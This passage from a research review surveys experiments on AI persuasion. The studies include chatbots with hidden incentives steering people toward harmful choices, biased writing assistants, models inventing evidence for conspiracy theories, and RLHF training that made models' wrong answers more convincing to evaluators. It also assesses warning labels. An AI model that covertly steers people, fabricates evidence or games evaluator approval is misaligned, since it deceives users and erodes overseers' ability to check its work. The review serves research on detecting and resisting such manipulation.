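Hiding its tactics might make a chatbot less persuasive, but the loss would be smaller if the tactics people notice are not the ones that persuade them. In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people considered hypothetical problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed these problems with a helpful assistant, an assistant with a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, or one with both that incentive and a set of established psychological tactics.

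On the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only the hidden incentive, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% when it was the helpful assistant. On the financial problems, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative assistants and roughly a third for the helpful one. (The paper gives the last figure as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another.) Adding the tactics therefore barely changed how often people made harmful choices.

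The tactics may have made the assistant's steering easier to notice. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned them in their feedback. On the financial problems, 13.2% of participants did so when the assistant had only the incentive and 28.9% when it also had the tactics. Each group had only about 38 people, so these percentages represent roughly 5 and 11 people, and the difference could be due to chance. Nobody mentioned ulterior motives for the helpful assistant, but people often don't voice suspicions unless asked. On the emotional problems, suspicion was rarer and did not differ significantly between the assistants. In every group, at least three-quarters of people called the assistant helpful.

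The much larger Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues also suggests that a chatbot often doesn't need conspicuous tactics to persuade people. The AI model always had a covert goal, and for some participants it was also told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. In conversations about public policy, these instructions raised the share of replies containing such techniques from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. In conversations about finance and health, they made it more persuasive on some measures.

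People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or encouraged people to distrust their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues mainly studied influence, not whether people noticed it. But if appeals to guilt and fear arouse suspicion, a persuader could drop them and remain almost as persuasive. The book chatbot's persuasiveness fell more when it hid its steering because it also gave up tactics that seem to have worked, such as neglecting the other books.

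### Suggestions that become one's own words

Writing assistants can steer people without holding a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. People with this assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

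*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, 2026) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools, some with an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of the tests. Those participants ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The assistant also had a stronger effect than showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote.

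The second experiment used other topics, such as the death penalty and fracking, and measured opinions weeks beforehand. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI suggestions, offers a possible explanation for why people fail to notice the influence. Suggestions that appear while people are still working out what to think affect which ideas feel natural to pursue next. Writers then adapt the suggested text to their own tone and experience, so the assistant's view of the issue becomes part of their own reasoning. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but this explanation would fit the evidence that people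 reconstruct their old opinions from their current ones.

The half-point shift is about as large as the one from the overt conversation about basic income (0.49 points on a scale of the same length), yet people seem to have been much less suspicious. That looks like an exception to the trade-off between hiding and persuading, though the topics and questions were different. Nobody in the first writing experiment used a balanced assistant, so the researchers could not tell whether people would have rated one differently. The experiment also didn't include a more forceful assistant, which might have changed more minds and been easier to notice.

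## Do better persuaders get noticed less?

Persuaders can get better at changing minds or at hiding the attempt, and one skill doesn't guarantee the other. In the basic income experiment, the chatbot that argued openly changed far more minds than the stealthy one and was also far easier to notice. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) also treats persuasion and deception as separate capabilities.

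Becoming more persuasive should make a persuader harder to notice only if being noticed reduces its influence. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to change as many minds as possible. If users resist whatever they recognise as persuasion, the training will favour replies that they don't recognise as persuasion. But if they change their minds anyway, the training won't favour hiding, and the chatbot may become both more persuasive and more obvious.

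A proper test would need persuaders of varying skill, a comparison group that only tries to inform, and a measure of detection sensitivity (d′) at each skill level. Few experiments come close. Most vary the persuader's skill without measuring detection, or measure something related to detection, such as whether people thought their partner was lying.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with unusually skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The opinion changes below are relative to those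 of people who chatted about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders had several advantages. The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. The typical canvasser had had about 10,000 conversations on the job. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

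Those who returned for coaching could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The highest estimated persuasiveness for any individual human was still 4 points below the AI average.

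The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way).

Slowing the AI also cut its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation, from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

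These are correlations between group averages, and the slower AI also gave people more time to think of objections, so claim density may not be the whole explanation. In the earlier conversations about conspiracy theories, beliefs did not change more when the model made more specific factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why more claims would persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that works on a particular listener. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be worrying because a persuader can produce a long list for almost any conclusion.

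Changing opinions and getting people to act are different skills. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for it increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI was better at both tasks, but the methods that suit each seem to differ. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between how much a type of AI conversation increased support for a petition and how many people it got to sign. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but was the worst for collecting signatures.

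Most of the change in opinion also faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effects on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### What the listeners noticed

After the policy conversations, participants rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05), which accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion. If half the partners had been accurate and half inaccurate, a correlation of this size would correspond to a d′ of about 0.1, less than half the 0.24 from the lie-detection experiments. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot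 was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The relationship could be stronger than it appears because of measurement error, since an automated system checked the claims and a quick rating is a crude measure of suspicion. But even if half the variation in each measure were noise, the true correlation would only be about 0.1.

The rating suggests that participants had very little ability to detect inaccuracy, so a more skilful persuader could hardly have reduced that ability. But the rating is about false claims, so it does not show whether people realised that their partner wanted to change their minds. It also doesn't compare skilled with unskilled persuaders.

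People generally rated the more persuasive partner higher. The full-speed AI scored about 12 points higher (out of 100) than the slowed-down version for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned from it. It also scored 6 to 7 points higher for how enjoyable it was and how well people felt it understood them. It scored lower only on seeming human, by 7.5 points, but it was still more persuasive. In the donation experiment, people found the AI more empathetic, more enjoyable and better informed than the canvassers.

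Listeners can rate a sales pitch highly even when they recognise it as one. Donors were more likely to report persuasive tactics, such as being led from small commitments to larger ones, with the AI than with the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these answers may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Still, the answers do not support the idea that the better persuader succeeded by seeming not to persuade.

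### More persuasive, less accurate

Making an AI model more persuasive often makes it less accurate, so the best AI persuaders might be the easiest to catch if listeners could detect false claims. The evidence for this drop in accuracy comes mainly from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that used a second model to pick the most persuasive reply at each turn. The study covered 76,977 people, 707 political issues and 466,769 factual claims.

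Picking replies this way made open-source models more persuasive but reduced the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it also reduced accuracy. Under this strategy, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

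The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average system in the study made 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A listener would hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about three times as many accurate ones.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly further but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The likelier explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model under pressure to produce many claims runs short of good ones. Training models to imitate successful conversations also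 made them 4.9 points more accurate but hardly changed their persuasiveness.

A fact-checker would therefore find more to object to in many of the more persuasive systems, but judging by the correlation of 0.05, ordinary listeners would barely notice.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A model arguing for a false conclusion should be at a disadvantage, because good evidence for it is scarcer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for this disadvantage in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, an automated check classified 91% of the theories as false.

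The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly, but 26.5% of the claims in favour were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against.

Participants also preferred the model that argued for the conspiracy. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the model that argued the other side. They said the pro-conspiracy model was more collaborative and told them more that they hadn't heard before. They saw the two models as about equally biased, which was reasonable if they took "biased" to mean having a fixed conclusion, since both models had one. But they apparently did not notice that one model was inventing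 much more of its case.

People had chosen theories they half believed, so they may have preferred the model arguing for the theory partly because it agreed with them. The ratings were similar in a second experiment with the standard GPT-4o. But Costello and colleagues also report that ratings pooled over all four experiments favoured the model arguing against the theory. This conflicts with their summary, so the preference for the model arguing in favour is clearest in the first two experiments.

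In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When asked to promote a conspiracy, it then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of about 12, partly because in 15% of these conversations it did not argue for the theory at all. Its arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective as before. The instruction did not fully solve the problem, because accurate claims can also mislead, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

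The last experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the conspiracy | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory despite its instructions. The other three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in more than accuracy. But one model moved people by 16 points even though nearly nine-tenths of its claims were false.

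In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common toward the truth. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The persuasion was also easy to reverse. After the researchers revealed the deception and a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People could evidently use accurate information, but they needed someone to tell them which claims were false.

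### Resisting wrong advice

None of these experiments gives a d′ for persuaders of different skill. The closest evidence comes from a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered ten questions with two possible answers each, either alone or while chatting with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader either the right or the wrong answer to defend. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

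In the table, a hit means rejecting a wrong answer and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. The d′ values are rough calculations from the published averages.

| | Correct when the persuader defended the right answer | Correct when the persuader defended the wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 |

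The top row shows how well people did from their own knowledge. Both kinds of persuader helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, and Claude had a larger effect in each direction. But d′ hardly changed. With either persuader, people resisted wrong advice no more than their own knowledge of the answers would predict. The study also reports how often people followed the advice, and these rates give a slightly different result, with a d′ of about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for the humans. On either measure, the more persuasive partner gained mainly because people followed it more often, whether or not it was right.

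This tests whether people who knew the advice "may or may not be helpful" could tell good advice from bad. It still doesn't test whether they noticed persuasive intent, because every persuader was trying to win.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per quiz question, because people followed its wrong advice less and less but kept following its right advice about as often. After people stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their rate of following Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no difference. If the drop occurred only because people who know more are harder to persuade, it should have appeared with human persuaders too.

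Claude may have been easier to recognise from one question to the next. A newer AI model counted many more repetitive rhetorical patterns in Claude's messages than in the humans'. If Claude was easier to recognise, people learned to notice the better persuader's unreliability, though only after they had caught it being wrong on a question they could answer themselves.

Confident language would have been a poor clue for spotting the better persuader. Liu and colleagues linked Claude's success to words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the 2026 experiments the AI used such words less than the human persuaders and still outperformed them.

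### Training on approval

A model can also become more convincing without anyone telling it to persuade. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the chatbot can raise its score by giving more wrong answers of that kind.

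Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People judged outputs produced before and after RLHF training. Experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and computing students had ten minutes for each program.

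The training barely improved the models' correctness, but it made their mistakes more convincing. Readers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. With a different reward model, based on general preferences about chatbots, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Leniency does not explain the result for programs, although more lenient evaluators would also accept more mistakes. Overall approval and overall errors both rose by about 14 points. Since correctness was nearly constant, the students must have accepted correct programs about as often as before and wrong ones more often. On a rough calculation, the students' d′ fell by about 0.5, which equals Ana and Ben's starting d′.

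The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the first model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or supported its answer with irrelevant quotations. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited the model's made-up statistics as a reason to agree with it.

The programming model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. They were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on tests.

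Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model did not have enough text to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised correctness from 49% to 72%.

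Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. People did accept more of the wrong answers and programs in the original experiment, but how often ordinary training has this effect is now in doubt. The researchers accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the original study provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in practice.

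### How selection removes the warning signs

Training a model on an evaluator's approval can improve its answers and also make its mistakes harder to see. In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 30 are wrong with a visible flaw, such as a contradiction, and 20 are wrong without one. An evaluator who can't check the facts accepts 20% of the answers with a visible flaw and 80% of the rest. Each round of training shifts the model towards each kind of answer in proportion to how often the evaluator accepted it.

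| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers with a visible flaw | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong answers without one | 20 | 28 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 44% | 75% |
| Evaluator's d′ | 1.0 | 0.2 |

(The numbers of answers after two rounds are rounded and so add up to 101.)

The evaluator's behavior doesn't change, but the share of wrong answers it catches falls from more than half to a quarter. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because answers with visible flaws disappear. Right answers also become more common, since the evaluator accepts them more often than wrong ones, so its approval is still useful here.

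That part of the benefit depends on the model being able to find right answers. If it can't, for example because most of the story is missing, training can only replace obvious mistakes with subtle ones. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that mistakes became more convincing while correctness improved little, whereas Chandna and colleagues found a large gain in correctness with the full stories.

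Better checking weakens the effect. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were correct, the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Giving evaluators more time or the full text would presumably help for the same reason, as would asking people to rate advice after they find out whether it worked. This is harder for questions that nobody can check, where evaluators have to rely on how an answer looks.

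Some warning signs may also survive because removing them makes an argument less persuasive. The book chatbot lost much of its influence when it had to hide its aim, and the AI debater lost its lead when it had to make fewer claims. Selecting for persuasiveness will not remove a sign that listeners ignore or even like. A conversation with 37 factual claims is unusual enough for an analyst to notice, but the person being persuaded is likely to think their partner is well informed.

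## Do warnings, training and detection tools help?

People who rarely notice optimized arguments on their own might do better if warned to expect one. Psychologists call this forewarning. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined decades of experiments in which researchers told people they were about to receive a message arguing against one of their views.

Some researchers measured warned people's opinions before the message arrived, and found that they had already moved towards it by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think people do this to avoid feeling gullible, since nobody can talk them into something they already partly accept. The shift seems superficial, because opinions returned to where they started when researchers cancelled the message. When the topic had immediate consequences for people, they tended to prepare objections instead.

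The warning made people more resistant to the message once it arrived. Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies, which Wood and Quinn describe, found an average correlation of 0.18 between warning and resistance, equivalent to a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation.

A warning can make people resist a message by prompting them to think of objections, or just by annoying them, because they dislike someone trying to change their minds. Neither requires them to work out what is wrong with the message. If warnings made people more discerning, they should protect people more from weak arguments than from strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant difference of this kind, but they had only 23 studies of opinions after a message and could have missed a moderate one.

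### When a disclosure makes the advice worse

Forewarning experiments use the same message with and without the warning, but a real persuader who knows about a warning can change the message. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some students, the "estimators", saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Others, the "advisors", examined the jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisors earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed high. In one group, a note in large type told the estimator that the advisor would earn more from a high guess.

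The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title reports what the advisors suggested and how far their suggestions exceeded their private estimates.

| Advisor's incentive | Average suggestion | Excess over private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | over $7 |

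Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, so estimators had to discount the advice by $4 more to do as well as they did without disclosure. Cain and colleagues report that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict of interest. They suggest that advisors exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect estimators to discount the advice and because they feel less guilty when estimators know about the incentive. The same researchers examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

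Guilt may not matter for an AI persuader, but the exaggeration could still happen. If a company trained a chatbot on conversations with people who had seen a warning, the training would reinforce the arguments that still persuaded them.

The dissertation also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. Each first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The researchers told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, and others that the person wanted a low one. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, but what students were told about the person's motive had no significant effect. The researchers assigned the motives regardless of whether the suggestion was high or low, so some students were told, implausibly, that a person who wanted a high answer had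 suggested a low one, or the reverse. Still, even students who knew which way someone was pushing them did not know how far, so they could not tell how much to correct.

### Labels on AI messages

Several governments have proposed or passed laws that require labels on AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such a label on 1,601 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, then read a message about it written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

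The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. About 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions moved about as much as those of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points). Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points, or 18%. Older people were somewhat less persuaded when the label named an AI author than when it named a human one.

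*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the label described the author as an expert AI model trained in US policy, which some readers may have taken as a recommendation rather than a warning. The label also didn't tell them whether the message was meant to inform or persuade them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites earlier studies in which people rated arguments as less persuasive, or liked them less, when a label named an AI author. But people's ratings of a message are a poor measure of how much it changes their opinions.

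### Warnings about tailored adverts

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a more informative warning in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. Microtargeting means tailoring messages to people's individual characteristics, in this case their openness to new experiences. Across three studies, 1,767 participants rated political adverts that either matched or did not match their personality. Half of the matching adverts had a popup saying that the advert seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably the result of microtargeting.

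| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not matching | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Matching, with popup | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Matching, no popup | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |

Participants found the matching adverts more persuasive with or without the popup. Carrella and colleagues consider the popup's effect negligible because it fell within a range they treat as practically zero, up to 0.126 points either way. But an effect within that range could still remove more than half of the advantage that matching gave an advert. In Study 2b, the popup could plausibly have removed anywhere from about 6% to 67% of the advantage. The studies show that the advantage survived the warning, but they are weaker evidence that the warning had no effect.

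The studies also measured how persuasive people found the adverts, not whether their opinions changed. Carrella and colleagues defend such ratings, but suggest that some participants may have read the popup as confirmation that the advert suited them. It is unclear how much tailoring helps persuaders. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones.

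### Warnings about flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. People generally like it and don't always notice it, since it confirms what they already think. Gushing praise may be easier to notice than quiet agreement. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users complained that flattering opening lines got in the way and made the model less credible. These complaints come from people who noticed the flattery, so they don't show how many others missed it.

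In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning, and the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as AI. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

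The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood and cared for, and the banners did not significantly change how sure they were that they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

The study's title overstates these results. The two stronger banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but both were nearly as large as the significant 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 or more. They could do so for only one of the four results for the two stronger banners, the effect of the strongest banner on willingness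 to make amends. The other three are inconclusive.

### A warning that worked

Orchinik and Rand (2026) had much more success in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their warning explained that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may select or slant information to favour one side.

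In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their minds, and only some of them saw this warning beforehand. In the first experiment, they discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, each participant discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

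The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). Averaged in points, the reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale, which is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that opinions moved on average without the warning. The two results differ because opinions moved by very different amounts on different topics, and the two methods of averaging give the topics different weights.

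Some of the 8.4 points probably came from strong opinions becoming milder when people were asked again, rather than from persuasion. A warning can't prevent that, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these percentages suggest.

### Why did this warning work?

| Content of the warning | Setting | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Little-known policies | None detected |
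| The advert seems tailored to you (Carrella and colleagues) | Political adverts | Ratings 0.03 to 0.06 lower on a five-point scale |
| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Personal conflicts | Not significant |
| AI models can have motives and select facts (Orchinik and Rand) | Political conversations | 48% less opinion change |

The contrast between the AI label and Orchinik and Rand's warning is clearest in percentages. In points, given the margins of error, the label's reduction could be as large as 1.7 and the warning's as small as 0.7, so the two could be closer than they look.

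Wording probably explains part of the difference. Orchinik and Rand's warning described a motive and a tactic, while the AI label only identified an author. In earlier experiments, people who had heard one side of a lawsuit made much better predictions after a question prompted them to consider the other side's arguments. A warning that a model may emphasise one side could work the same way, by reminding people to ask what is missing.

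But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the sycophancy banners described the chatbot's bias just as clearly and stayed on screen throughout. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, some participants also learned which position the model had been instructed to argue for, but this had no detectable further effect. That result is imprecise, and most of these participants would soon have worked out the model's position from the conversation.

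A better explanation may be that warnings help people keep an opinion they already have. Most of Orchinik and Rand's participants were talking to a model that disagreed with them, so the warning gave them a reason not to change their minds. In the sycophancy experiment, the chatbot took the user's side, and people who discounted its advice had to consider that they might have behaved badly. Wood and Quinn's studies also fit this explanation, since they all used messages that contradicted people's views.

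Several of the failures involved people who had little to defend. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that few people had firm opinions about, and the students guessing the population of the United States probably had no attachment to a particular number. Shoppers looking for an ebook had not yet made a choice to defend, and "Sponsored" labels with a warning did not significantly reduce how often they picked a sponsored one.

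The subject of the conversation seems to matter less. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. If warnings worked because people are more guarded about politics, they should have helped there too. But the experiments differ in many other ways. A proper test would give the same warning to people whose chatbot agreed with them and to people whose chatbot did not.

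### Were people just giving the expected answer?

Participants who have read that AI can manipulate them may guess that the researchers want them to resist, and could then report less opinion change than they experienced. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The forewarning experiments give some reason to worry about it, because people who expected a message changed their stated opinions, then changed them back when the message was cancelled.

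Orchinik and Rand's results offer some evidence that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, although participants trying to please might well have reported less trust. The main measure in the first experiment included a decision about which of two charities should receive a $100 donation, though this was only one of five items. The sycophancy banners suggested the desired answer just as plainly as the warning, but participants did not clearly give it.

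None of this rules out a demand effect, and Orchinik and Rand measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. Surveying the same people weeks later, without mentioning AI, would help show whether their opinions had really changed less.

A warning that works in an experiment may also be less effective elsewhere. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosures work best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Everyone who saw Orchinik and Rand's warning then talked to a model that really was trying to persuade them. If the warning appeared above every chatbot conversation, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, people would probably stop paying attention to it.

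### Would it also weaken accurate arguments?

A warning that halves the influence of misleading arguments could also halve the influence of good ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, and they call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical. Their warning did not change people's trust in AI, which they take as a sign that it was at least somewhat targeted. But a person can trust AI as much as before and still discount everything it tells them about politics.

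There is also little sign that people discounted some arguments more than others. In the first experiment, the model relied on facts with some participants and on emotional appeals with others. The percentage reduction did not vary significantly between these two strategies, or across the 15 topics of the second experiment. If the warning had made people more discerning, it might have worked better against emotional appeals, though the facts may also have been one-sided.

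In one quiz, Claude raised scores from 70.2% to 82.4% when it defended the right answer and lowered them to 55.1% when it defended the wrong one. A warning that made people more sceptical of Claude in general would reduce both effects. If it halved them, the scores would be 76.3% and 62.7%, and whether the warning helped overall would depend on how often Claude was right.

| Share of Claude's advice that is right | Score without warning | Score with warning |
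|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| 90% | 79.7% | 74.9% |

The warning helps only if fewer than about 55% of Claude's answers are right. When 90% are right, people do nearly 5 percentage points worse with it. A warning like this makes sense for a chatbot that a political campaign runs, but it could do harm on one that mostly gives good medical advice.

### Training people to recognise manipulation

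Training could avoid this problem if it made people more discerning instead of just more suspicious. One popular approach is inoculation, which shows people weak or clearly explained examples of manipulation so they can resist real attempts later. The game *Bad News* takes this approach, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis found that it mostly made players more suspicious, not more discerning.

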